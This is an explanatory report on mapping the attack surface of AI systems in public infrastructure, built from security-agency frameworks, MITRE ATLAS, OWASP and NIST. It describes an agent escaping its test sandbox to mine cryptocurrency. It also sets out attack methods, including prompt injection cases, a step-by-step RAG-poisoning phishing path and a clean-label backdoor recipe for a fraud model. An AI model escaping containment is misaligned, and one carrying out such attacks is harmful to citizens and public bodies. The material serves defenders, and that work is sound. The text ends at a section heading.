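# Mapping the attack surface of AI systems in public infrastructure and deriving security recommendations

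## AI in public infrastructure and what an attack surface is

Public infrastructure means the systems behind essential and government services, such as energy, water, health, transport, taxation and benefits, whether the state or a private operator runs them. The bodies responsible for these services increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, answer questions from the public and process cases. Each use gives attackers new places to interfere. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something in, take something out or change how the system behaves. Security agencies in several countries have begun to map these points for AI systems in public infrastructure so that operators can decide which to protect first.

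### Three deployments

A grid operator has to match electricity supply to demand at every moment, so it needs to predict demand hours or days ahead. A forecasting model learns how past consumption varied with factors such as the weather, the hour and the day of the week, and uses current readings to produce a forecast. Staff or programs then use the forecast to plan the distribution of power. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), describes a hypothetical attack on such a system. A disgruntled employee alters the records of past usage, which makes the forecasts wrong, and the system then distributes power badly, causing shortages in some areas and overloads in others. The employee does not need to know how the model works. If forecasts feed straight into operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor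 or control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and signals, a wrong forecast can have physical effects before anyone has looked at it.

The second deployment, GOV.UK Chat, is real and answers questions about British government services. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) lists benefits, tax, driving and transport among the topics people asked about most. The chatbot uses a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that produces text or commands in response to written input. As well as its training, the LLM draws on a retrieval store, a collection of documents from which a system fetches passages and adds them to the model's input. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025, describes the steps. A user types a question into the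 GOV.UK app. A program rejects the question if it contains something that looks like a phone number, email address or card number. Otherwise the system saves the question, searches the store for passages close to it in meaning, and passes them to a Claude model supplied by Anthropic and running on Amazon's cloud. The model drafts an answer, a further pass through an LLM checks the draft, and the app shows the result with links to the source pages.

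At the time of the record, the store held about 100,000 of the site's more than 700,000 pages, and the service was still a pilot for at most 2,000 users. In May 2026 the Government Digital Service, which builds it, began opening it to everyone with the app, which had 563,000 registered users by then, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026).

GOV.UK Chat explains the rules but does not decide claims. In September 2026, the United States launched a comparable assistant, America.gov, which draws on more than 29,000 official sources. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, reported that users can upload PDF letters from agencies and ask about them, and that the site is planned to handle forms, applications and renewals from 2027. An attacker who manipulates an assistant that only explains rules can mislead its users, and once the assistant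 can also submit forms, the same manipulation might alter an official record.

An AI agent is a system in which a model plans steps and carries them out through software tools, with little or no approval of each step. In another of NCSC-IE's invented scenarios, a public body uses agents to sort tax cases, apply the rules and take follow-up actions across its filing systems. A criminal exploits a flaw in the platform that coordinates the agents. The agents then skip fraud checks, switch off warning flags and pay out many false refunds, while the criminal copies taxpayers' data through the agents' database connections.

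### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to cause harm, such as the flaw in the tax platform. A threat is a person or event that could exploit that weakness, in this case a criminal who wants refunds. Risk combines the likelihood that this happens with the amount of harm that would follow. The same flaw in a platform that could only draft letters would still be a vulnerability, but the risk would be far lower because the agents could not pay anyone. A security control is a technical or organisational measure that lowers a specific risk, such as requiring an official to approve every refund above a set amount.

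An attack path is a sequence of steps from an attacker's entry point to a specific harm. In the tax scenario, the path runs from the flaw in the platform to control of the agents, then to the disabled fraud checks, and finally to the payment. A security control at any step may be enough to stop the attack, which is one reason to map whole paths as well as entry points.

A trust boundary is a line in a system across which data or commands pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. In GOV.UK Chat, a question crosses such a boundary when it leaves the user's phone and reaches the government's servers, and the check for card numbers happens at this boundary. Text crosses a less obvious one whenever a department publishes or updates a page, because an automatic queue sends the text towards the store from which the model may later receive it. Trusting these pages is reasonable because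 officials write them, but the assistant's answers then depend on who can publish. A PDF that a member of the public uploads to America.gov deserves much less trust, since anyone could have written it.

Security specialists usually sort harms by three properties a system should have. One is confidentiality, which means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, threatened confidentiality and was made public in 2025. An attacker could email instructions to someone whose organisation used Copilot. When Copilot later retrieved the email while answering one of that person's questions, it would gather private information from earlier chats and send it to the attacker, even if the victim had clicked on nothing.

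Integrity means that data and outputs are correct and that nobody has altered them without permission. The employee who rewrites the grid's usage records damages the integrity of the records and then of the forecasts. Availability means that the system works when people need it. NCSC-IE warns of "unbounded consumption", where a system doesn't limit the number or size of requests, so an attacker can exhaust its computing capacity or run up its bill. Assistants are rather exposed to this because one question can set off several runs of a model, so answering a flood of questions takes much more computing than sending it.

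The three properties are less clear-cut in practice than in theory. Smith and Ingram (2025) argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that attackers who once sought access to networks are turning to the outputs of AI systems, by slowing the systems down, making them less accurate, or flooding their operators with false alarms. Smith and Ingram, who work at the US research centre Sandia National Laboratories, support this with examples and their own experience rather than counts of incidents, so it is hard to tell how far the shift has gone. But the possibility matters for monitoring, because a forecasting service can answer every request on time while its forecasts are useless.

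### What AI adds to ordinary IT security

Programmers write the rules of conventional software, and a reviewer can read them. A machine learning model gets its behaviour from data. The grid forecaster's estimate of how much more electricity people use on a cold Monday comes from training on past records, and it is stored across many numerical settings, not stated in a line of code. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can therefore change the model's behaviour. This is called data poisoning, and a reviewer who reads only the code will find nothing wrong.

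Systems built on LLMs have a further weakness that the forecaster does not. Ordinary software can usually keep instructions apart from data. For instance, a database can receive a command and a user's name as separate items, so that the name never runs as a command. An LLM receives the operator's instructions, the retrieved passages and the user's question as text in a single channel. According to NCSC-IE, models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious content in the data they process, and this is the fundamental vulnerability behind prompt injection, in which a model takes text supplied to it as an instruction. Operators can reduce the danger without removing it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether users could push GOV.UK Chat outside its intended use, and DSIT report that the system proved resilient overall but that no one can guarantee every such attempt will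 fail.

Behaviour can also change after an update. This is true of all software to some extent, but the changes are harder to list for a new version of a model. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, suspended its chatbot Tessa after a move to a generative AI system led it to give harmful dieting advice. NCSC-IE put this down to insufficient testing after the update. The body responsible for a system may not control when it changes. The GOV.UK team does not train the model behind its assistant and watches for changes that might affect it, and the contents of the store change daily. A security test covers one version of the model, with one set of instructions and one state of the store, so how long its result stays valid is a matter of judgement.

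AI systems are also exposed to conventional attacks, because they are still software on a network, with passwords, servers, administrators and suppliers. Smith and Ingram describe the model as a single component of a larger system. They think that conventional attacks on that component are often more practical than the mathematical ones that fill the academic literature, provided the attacker already has access. The record of incidents offers some support. In 2024 attackers exploited flaws in Ray, an open-source framework for running AI workloads, to execute their own code on AI clusters and steal data, without having to fool a model. The criminal in the tax scenario also starts with an ordinary software flaw. The AI increases the scale of the damage, because agents that already have permission to pay refunds will pay a great many before anyone notices.

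### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and failures

Public discussion of "AI threats" often groups together attacks on AI, attacks carried out with AI, and failures, which call for different responses. In an attack on AI, the AI system is the target, as with EchoLeak. In an attack carried out with AI, the attacker uses AI as a tool, and the target may contain no AI. For example, criminals who lock an organisation's files for ransom can use coding assistants to write the malicious program faster and language models to write convincing emails to staff. A failure involves no attacker, as when the US property company Zillow ended its home-buying programme in 2021, with losses of about $300 million, after its pricing model overvalued houses in a fast-changing market.

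Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) divides its work along similar lines. Kühn (2025), in *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, lists security for AI, attacks that use AI, and the use of AI for defence. The list has no separate category for failures, but *Herausforderungen der Künstlichen Intelligenz im Kontext der Cybersicherheitsentwicklung* (Plattner, 2024), a presentation by the BSI's president, does cover them. It separates the weaknesses that language models show in proper use, such as invented facts and results that are hard to reproduce, from attacks specific to AI.

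The main reason to distinguish attacks from failures is that attackers adapt. If a forecasting model makes errors in one kind of weather, the operator can estimate how often that weather occurs and plan for it. An attacker who learns of the same weakness will trigger the error deliberately, at the worst moment, and will try something else once the operator has fixed it. Past failure rates are therefore a poor guide to the risk of attack. NCSC-IE's cyber security assessment includes the Zillow and Tessa failures as case studies alongside real attacks, and a reader who counted them all as attacks would overestimate how often AI systems have been attacked.

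Still, failures belong on the map because they reveal weaknesses that an attacker could use, and some cases are hard to classify at first. In 2025, the developers of a research system called the Agentic Learning Ecosystem reported that one of their agents had escaped its test environment through insecure connections and begun mining cryptocurrency. They noticed because of unusual network traffic, which could also have been a sign of an intruder. No outsider had directed the agent, so this was a failure rather than an attack, but an intruder could have exploited the same poor isolation.

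### Who does the mapping

The BSI studies new threats to AI systems and develops countermeasures and test methods. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps operators of critical infrastructure protect themselves. It led the 2023 international guidelines on developing AI systems securely with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises government, companies and the public on cyber security. NCSC-IE does the same for Ireland. It based its assessment of public sector AI on published standards, interviews and a survey that only twelve people answered. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence and security agency, houses the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which led joint guidance in 2024 for organisations that use AI. The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) publishes frameworks for securing AI systems across the EU. MITRE, a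 US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes standards and guidelines, including SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls that it is now adapting to AI.

NIST's project has changed its name because of an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

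For now, the order defines SI as what US law already defines as AI, meaning machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. "Super Intelligence" in a federal document can therefore refer to a simple program that forecasts electricity demand, although the technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability.

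Readers will see both "AI" and "SI" for some time. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the web pages of several departments in December 2026, and California has ordered its own agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". NIST switched on 20 October. Its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) became *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, but it left its earlier publications unchanged, so a search for the project's documents has to use both titles.

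## Listing the AI systems in use and breaking them into parts

A mapping starts with an inventory of the AI systems in use, because a system missing from the inventory will also be missing from every ranking, test and contract based on it. The mapping team then breaks each listed system into parts and notes the known attacks on each part.

### Official registers

US federal agencies have to report how they use AI, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines their reports into a public inventory. The latest edition covers 2025 and came out in April 2026. It lists 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, about half, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

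Those totals suggest growth of 105%, but the true rate is uncertain. The figure in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* implies about 2,100 use cases in 2024. The number of agencies also varies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 41, up from 21 in 2023. Part of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to include research projects it used to leave out.

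The inventory's omissions matter more for mapping the attack surface than its growth rate. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not report to the inventory, and other agencies can leave out national security uses. Agencies also decide which of their uses are "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. The 445 entries with this label are subject to minimum risk management rules. Agencies presumed that another 110 uses were high-impact but then concluded that they were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test is extremely narrow, and the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler said it can be really hard to tell whether a use meets it. A mapping team that relied on the label could miss a tool that only summarises case files for an official, even though an attacker who controlled the summaries could sway the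 official's decisions.

Agencies also register AI by use case, which makes it awkward to map the systems that attackers target. GovExec found 102 use cases that run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot. A single flaw like EchoLeak could affect many of them, so a mapping team would want to group them under the product. A single use case may also combine several models and databases that each need their own entry.

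### Embedded AI and shadow AI

Much of the AI in a public body is part of products it bought for other reasons. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) says it is impracticable to report every instance of AI in off-the-shelf commercial products individually. Agencies instead report such uses together and certify each year that they exist. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), for instance, has one list of individual use cases and another of consolidated ones. According to FedScoop, the lists of commercial AI uses that some agencies shared for 2025 include chatbots and features built into Adobe programs and iPhones.

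Grouping these uses is reasonable in a public report, but a single line can cover a very widely used tool. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. An internal inventory needs more detail, because a "summarise" button in a document editor may send the whole document to the vendor or to a model run by another company. To find such features, the operator has to go through its software contracts and ask each supplier which functions use AI, whose model they call, where the data goes and whether an administrator can switch them off. A bill of materials, which lists a product's components, would supply some of this information if the contract required one.

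Shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use for work without approval, has no contract to review. The main dangers, according to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, are that a consumer AI service may store sensitive text or use it to improve the product, outside the organisation's security arrangements, and that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the tool may reach the data and services the tool uses.

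Network discovery can find some of these tools. Security staff search the records of outgoing connections for the addresses of known AI services, and check browser extensions, installed programs and the permissions that employees have granted to outside apps. These checks will usually catch someone who pastes case notes into a chatbot on an office laptop, but not on a private phone. They also often miss AI features embedded in other software, because the traffic goes to the vendor's ordinary address. The findings need checking too, because unexplained chatbot traffic might come from an intruder rather than a colleague. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue of attacks on AI, includes malware that opens a public AI assistant in a browser and relays the attacker's commands through it.

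Comparing the results of two search methods gives a rough estimate of how many systems are still missing from the list. Suppose that contracts reveal 40 systems and network records reveal 30, with 20 on both lists, for a total of 50. The contract search found 20 of the 30 systems in the network records, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all systems, there are 60 in total and about ten remain unlisted. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The calculation assumes that the two methods are independent, but they are not. A chatbot on a private phone, for example, appears in neither contracts nor network records, so the true number is probably higher.

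### The Irish assessment

NCSC-IE took a broader approach in its assessment of public sector AI, which came out on 30 June 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI guidelines set out for public sector adoption* (2026). The work had five phases:

1. Staff reviewed international standards, guidance from other security agencies and industry reports on threats.
2. They designed the assessment and presented it to GovCORE, an NCSC-IE group, to check that it was relevant to public bodies.
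3. They surveyed GovCORE online about current uses of AI, perceived risks and the help that organisations wanted.
4. They interviewed representatives of selected public bodies about their AI systems, security problems and plans.
5. They analysed the material and drafted the assessment.

The result is a general picture of the risks and not a register of Irish systems. NCSC-IE leaves each body to list its own.

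#### What twelve answers can support

Twelve of the 77 people NCSC-IE invited to take the survey answered (16%), representing eight government departments and four agencies. Nine of these organisations had policies and some basic security controls for AI. Seven planned to pilot new AI tools over the next year and six planned to expand existing ones, but only three planned new security controls. Seven respondents named data quality as an obstacle to using AI securely, seven named data protection and six named a shortage of skilled staff, while only one named budget or resources.

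Eleven of the twelve respondents were concerned about shadow AI, seven of them very concerned. Cloud-based LLMs were the most common kind of AI, but half the organisations offered them to only some of their staff. NCSC-IE sees this as sensible caution in some cases, and in others as a gap that staff may fill with unapproved tools. Five respondents said they had not implemented AI embedded in existing software, which is surprising given how many office programs now include it. They may have switched the features off, or may not have known they were there.

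The survey is good evidence that these problems exist in some Irish public bodies, but poor evidence of how common they are. It could suggest questions for interviews or a larger study. Even if the twelve were a random sample from a large population, the 95% confidence interval for the share concerned about shadow AI would run from about 62% to almost 100%. For an answer that six of the twelve gave, it would run from 21% to 79%, and a difference between seven answers and six is not meaningful.

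The twelve respondents were not a random sample, however, and people who worry about AI security may have been more likely to reply. The share of all 77 people who were concerned about shadow AI could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 65 who did not reply were concerned, to 99%, if all of them were. The question also measured concern rather than use, so the answers can't be used to estimate how much shadow AI there is.

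NCSC-IE concludes from the survey and interviews that AI adoption across the Irish public sector is early but accelerating, and its companion guidelines, *NCSC Secure AI Adoption 2026* (2026), repeat this. The stated plans of a dozen organisations at one point in time are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may well be right.

#### Six classes of asset

The asset classification does not depend on the survey and is probably the most reusable part of the assessment. It gives a public body six headings for its own inventory, with the main threats under each.

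| Asset class | What it includes | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Citizens' personal data, classified and commercial information, training datasets, logs | Data poisoning, model poisoning, model inversion, data manipulation, data theft |
| Identity and access management | User permissions, service accounts, keys, suppliers' support access | Prompt injection, model extraction, excessive agency |
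| ICT infrastructure, including AI models | Networks, servers, applications, databases, backups, models | Credential compromise, model inversion, model extraction, supply chain vulnerabilities |
| AI agents | Agents, the platforms that coordinate them, their connectors and accounts | Manipulation through prompt injection or data poisoning, agent abuse, excessive agency |
| Operational processes | Service workflows, decision-making, incident response, change management | System prompt leakage, data poisoning |
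| Vendors | External suppliers, cloud services, third-party software | Model inversion, model extraction, supply chain attacks |

Model poisoning means altering a model's parameters directly rather than through its training data. In model inversion, an attacker queries a model and uses the outputs to reconstruct sensitive training data. In model extraction, the attacker copies the model's behaviour or parameters. Excessive agency means an AI system has more functions, permissions or freedom than its task needs.

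The table is more useful as a starting point for identifying threats than as a checklist. For example, GOV.UK Chat answers questions without acting as an agent, so its model belongs under infrastructure, but that row does not include prompt injection. NCSC-IE says the table lists only some of the main threats. The classes also overlap, since keys belong to identity management but their theft appears under infrastructure.

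#### Five stages of a system's life

NCSC-IE also sorts risks by the stage at which they arise. The design-stage risks are a missing AI threat model, unclear roles, unmanaged use of third-party AI and insecure procurement. In a hypothetical scenario, a department's consultants choose a model based on cost and performance, and its diplomatic advice turns out to favour a foreign state's interests.

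Development has the longest list of risks: supply chain vulnerabilities, insecure training environments, inadequate testing, a lack of protection against changes to the model, poor test data, data poisoning, leaks of sensitive data and weak records of where data and models came from. Deployment adds exposed interfaces, weak access management, insecure connections to other systems and unbounded consumption.

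During maintenance, the risks are limited monitoring of AI-specific problems, slow patching, inappropriate outputs, data leaks and attempted intrusions. At the end of a system's life, old models and datasets may be left unsecured, and logs or outputs may remain without an owner.

The stages overlap. NCSC-IE lists data poisoning under development, but in its own example a grid employee alters past usage records during maintenance. An operator that retrains its forecasting model every month repeats the development stage each time, so the team should recheck the development risks with each retraining.

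### Taking one system apart

A team can use asset classes to identify what is worth protecting, but it also needs to know where an attacker could get in. To find out, it breaks a system into parts and asks who can write to each part, who can read it and where data crosses a trust boundary. For example, a benefits office might download an open model and run it on its own servers as an assistant that answers claimants' questions, reads letters they upload, looks up their cases and books appointments.

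| Part | Who can write to it | Who can read it | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interface | Claimants, and whoever wrote the letters they upload | Claimants see the answers | From the public to the office's servers |
| System prompt: the office's standing instructions to the model | The office's developers | Developers, and users who get the model to reveal it | Between the office's instructions and other text in the model's input |
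| Model weights: the numerical settings that training produces | The model's developer, and anyone who can replace the files | Everyone, since the model is public | From the supplier to the office |
| Serving software: programs that run the model and handle requests | Administrators, and maintainers of the packages it uses | Administrators, who may also see requests | From outside software projects to the office's servers |
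| Retrieval store | Staff who publish documents, and automatic imports | Administrators directly, and claimants through their questions | From document sources to the model's input |
| Memory: notes kept between conversations | The model, based on what users tell it | The model in later conversations | From one conversation to the next |
| Tools: programs the model can call | Their developers, and anyone who can edit the data they fetch | The model reads descriptions and results | From the model to the case database and calendar |
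| Credentials: passwords and keys | Administrators | Serving software and tools, and anyone who finds a stray copy | From the assistant to other systems |
| Logs | The software, which copies in users' text | Support staff, auditors and monitoring suppliers | From the live system to staff and outside firms |
| Retired copies | Anyone whose access was never removed | The same people | From the live system to archives with weaker protection |

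An attack can start outside the assistant, in a system that the office never intended to connect to it. MITRE's ATLAS entry *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* describes malicious instructions that remain in a victim's system until an AI reads them. They could arrive through a complaint form with no direct link to the assistant, if staff later copy complaints into a folder that the retrieval store indexes. The people who built the assistant may not know that the form exists.

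The office intends to keep the system prompt secret, but NCSC-IE reports that a Stanford University student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions with a single crafted prompt. Developers should therefore assume that users can read the system prompt, and should keep passwords out of it.

If the office rented a model instead, as GOV.UK Chat does, the supplier would control the weights. Running its own copy gives the office control over updates but makes it responsible for the serving software. A vulnerability in Langflow, a package for building AI systems, exposed thousands of installations.

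Read access to the retrieval store needs particular care because claimants, who cannot open the store directly, can reach its contents through the assistant. MITRE's *RAG Databases* warns that such a store can hold most of an organisation's internal documents. Some of these may contain passwords, which an attacker could obtain by asking the assistant for them, as MITRE's *RAG Credential Harvesting* describes. The office should therefore keep internal documents out of a store that serves the public, or check the user's permissions before each passage reaches the model.

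Memory is easy to overlook because the boundary lies between the time text is saved and the time it is read, rather than between two machines. A malicious instruction in an ordinary conversation disappears when the conversation ends, but one saved to memory affects every later session that reads it, as Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* notes. If the office shared one memory among all claimants, one person's text could affect the answers everyone else receives.

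The team has to consider a tool's program separately from the data it fetches. MITRE's ATLAS has one entry for a malicious tool, such as an email program that sends the requested message and secretly copies in the attacker. Another entry, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, covers a legitimate tool that fetches malicious content. Inspecting the tool's code would help only against the first. A tool's credentials limit the damage in either case, since a key that can only book appointments cannot be used to change a payment, whatever the model has read.

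Logs contain whatever claimants typed, including medical or financial details, and often more people have access to them than to the case files. If staff use a second AI tool to summarise the logs, an attack contained in them can also reach that tool.

Systems being retired are dangerous mainly because people stop monitoring them. In NCSC-IE's scenario for the end-of-life stage, a water operator is replacing its AI systems, and a cyber-espionage group breaks into a third-party system due for decommissioning. The group alters it to give false water quality readings, and contamination goes unnoticed. The old system was still supplying readings, so the operator should have protected it until it was switched off.

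A forecasting model needs a shorter table, listing sensor feeds, training records, weights and forecasts. If its forecasts reach physical equipment, the team also has to place the system in the layered model that engineers use for industrial networks.

### Attaching known attacks

With a threat catalogue, a team doesn't have to think of every attack itself. MITRE ATLAS groups attacks by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal, such as initial access or exfiltration (getting data out). Under each tactic, it lists techniques for achieving that goal. Release 2026.07 (end of July 2026) has 16 tactics. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so newer releases have probably followed.

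MITRE's entry AML.T0070, RAG Poisoning, covers attacks on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers with the help of a retrieval store. The attacker puts malicious content where the store will index it, perhaps worded so that it always comes up for a particular question. The content may be false information or hidden instructions to the model. MITRE marks the technique as relevant to generative and agentic AI and rates its maturity as "Demonstrated".

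Maturity refers to the evidence behind a technique. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, as MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains. "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a realistic test or exercise, and "Realized" means that attackers have used it in a real incident. The labels are a rough guide at best. For example, ATLAS rates extracting a system prompt as "Feasible" in one entry and discovering a system prompt as "Demonstrated" in another, although the two entries describe much the same thing.

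To link RAG Poisoning to the benefits office's retrieval store, the team compares the attacker's requirements with the table of parts. The attacker must be able to get a document into the store, which a dishonest employee or an outsider with a stolen staff account can do. A claimant can do so only if the system saves uploaded letters there, so the team checks whether it does. The team then records the technique's number, the ATLAS release, the entry point and who could use it.

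Techniques can then be combined into an attack path. For example, an attacker reads public documents to learn which sources the assistant uses (AML.T0064), writes a false notice telling claimants to confirm their bank details on a new website (AML.T0066), and gets the notice into the store (AML.T0070). The assistant repeats the notice with a citation (AML.T0067.000), and claimants enter their details on the website. The path shows where the office could intervene, for instance by having a second person approve new documents or by blocking links to outside websites.

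ATLAS recommends limiting the release of technical information about an organisation's AI, but governments publish registers and transparency records so that citizens can hold them to account. A sensible compromise may be to publish each system's purpose, supplier and safeguards, and keep the list of its parts in an internal register. That register would also need protection because it would be useful to attackers.

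The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community, publishes shorter lists that are easier to start from. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. Prompt injection ranks first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain weaknesses, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption and misinformation. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the last three as exposure of hidden context, flaws in the numerical index that a retrieval store searches, and failure to check the model's output before other software uses it. The entry for prompt injection, LLM01, covers text that a user types and text that the system retrieves. The benefits office would list it as a risk for the user interface, retrieval store, memory and tools.

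The order of the OWASP Top 10 reflects opinion more than incidents. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* reports that a community vote counts for 75% of the ranking and evidence from 7,714 incidents for 25%. Prompt injection ranks first despite few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning roughly that defenders are already stopping many attempts. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers had easier ways in or if victims failed to notice attacks. It is therefore safer to use the list to decide which risks to look for than to estimate how often they occur.

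The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 is a separate list for agents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* says that agents bring new risks across tools, identities, supply chains and memory. The list's first entry, ASI01, is Agent Goal Hijack, in which an attacker changes an agent's goal, for example through text in a document it reads. At the benefits office, a letter that caused the assistant to cancel other people's appointments would fall under both ASI01 and LLM01. OWASP cross-references the LLM list to the agentic one and to ATLAS, which helps a team avoid counting one attack as several.

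Servers, passwords and databases also need a conventional catalogue of attack techniques. MITRE's ATT&CK, the general counterpart of ATLAS, lists 227 techniques against enterprise networks in the edition described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Many ATLAS entries link to ATT&CK, including the one on unsecured credentials.

### When the map goes out of date

A change of supplier can make a system's breakdown out of date. GovExec found Anthropic's Claude 25 times in the 2025 US inventory, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. After a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. A system that switches to another company's model gets new weights and probably new credentials, its logs may go to a different firm, and the old setup becomes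 a retired copy. The register might still describe the use case in the same words. FedScoop reports that some agencies do not keep the required ID for each use case, so an outsider cannot always tell whether entries from two different years refer to the same use.

Less visible changes can do more harm. ATLAS describes suppliers who publish a harmless component, wait until organisations adopt it, and then release a malicious update. This works because buyers tend to examine a component most closely before they first use it. The team will not catch such an update with an annual inventory, so it should also revisit the map whenever a model, tool, supplier or permission changes.

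The catalogues also lag behind attacks. ATLAS grew from 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025 to about 170 in its May 2026 release, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. Some of the additions covered attacks that specialists already knew. The security company Invariant Labs described malicious instructions hidden in the descriptions of agents' tools in April 2025, but ATLAS gained its entry on poisoned tools almost a year later, on 30 March 2026. In the meantime, a team relying only on ATLAS would have had no specific entry to attach to the tool descriptions in its system. Monthly releases should shorten the delay, but someone still has to see an attack, report it and write it up before it can be added.

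Assessments based on the catalogues become outdated when the catalogues are revised. NCSC-IE drew on OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications, and OWASP replaced that list within five weeks of the Irish publication. The new list moved excessive agency from sixth place to third and replaced "system prompt leakage", which NCSC-IE lists among its main threats, with the broader "hidden context exposure". The underlying attacks did not change in those five weeks, but a department comparing its Irish checklist with the new OWASP list would need to know which edition each one used.

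## Attacks on training data, models and suppliers

MITRE and OWASP list attacks that a team can match to the parts of its system, but the team still has to judge which ones an attacker could carry out there. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning helps because it sorts attacks partly by what the attacker needs.

### How NIST sorts the attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates predictive AI, which produces a label or a number, from generative AI, which produces content such as text. It sorts attacks on each kind by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

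Attacks take place during either training or deployment. Their goals largely match confidentiality, integrity and availability, except that researchers in this field call confidentiality "privacy" and extend it to secret details of the model itself. Generative AI has a fourth goal, misuse, in which a user gets around the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce.

Access means what the attacker can control or reach, such as the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives after deployment. Some attackers can only send queries and read the answers. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds control over documents and web pages that the model reads, which allows indirect prompt injection.

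Most outsiders start with little or no knowledge of a system, which limits them to black-box attacks. A white-box attack requires full knowledge of the system. But anyone can download an open model and study its weights, so the benefits office that built its assistant on one has given attackers much of what they need for a white-box attack.

| Attack | Stage | Access the attacker needs | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
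| Data poisoning | Training | Some of the training data | Usually integrity or availability |
| Model poisoning | Training, or at a supplier | The model's parameters or training code | Usually integrity or availability |
| Evasion | Deployment | An input to the model | Integrity |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Queries | Privacy of the model |
| Recovery of training data | Deployment | Queries, or sometimes the weights | Privacy of the people in the data |

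The taxonomy deliberately leaves out ordinary attacks on the software and servers around a model. ATT&CK covers those attacks. Each attack in the taxonomy has an identifier, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on one of the pages that list the identifiers, so a team should check the correction before copying the identifiers into its register.

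### Poisoning

Suppose a benefits office trains a model to select claims for a fraud check, using past claims that caseworkers have labelled honest or fraudulent. The crudest form of data poisoning is to swap the labels on many claims to make the model useless. The office would probably notice, because the model would do badly on test claims. An attacker who wants only certain claims to pass can leave the model's decisions on other claims unchanged, which makes the attack much harder to spot.

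One way to do this is with a backdoor, a hidden rule that the model applies only when its input contains a particular trigger. A fraud ring might plant one without breaking into anything:

1. The ring chooses a rare detail as the trigger, such as the name of a small employer.
2. Its members submit a number of honest claims that name this employer, and caseworkers correctly mark them as honest.
3. The office retrains the model, which learns to associate the employer's name with honesty.
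4. The ring submits fraudulent claims that name the employer, and the model lets them through.

The attack's success depends on how many claims the ring can submit and how heavily the model relies on the employer's name. Vassilev and colleagues call this a clean-label attack because the attacker does not control the labels. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks in which the attacker also sets the labels, but they are more realistic. Checking the caseworkers' decisions would not reveal the attack, and an accuracy test could reveal it only if some of the test claims named the employer.

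#### How many documents a backdoor needs

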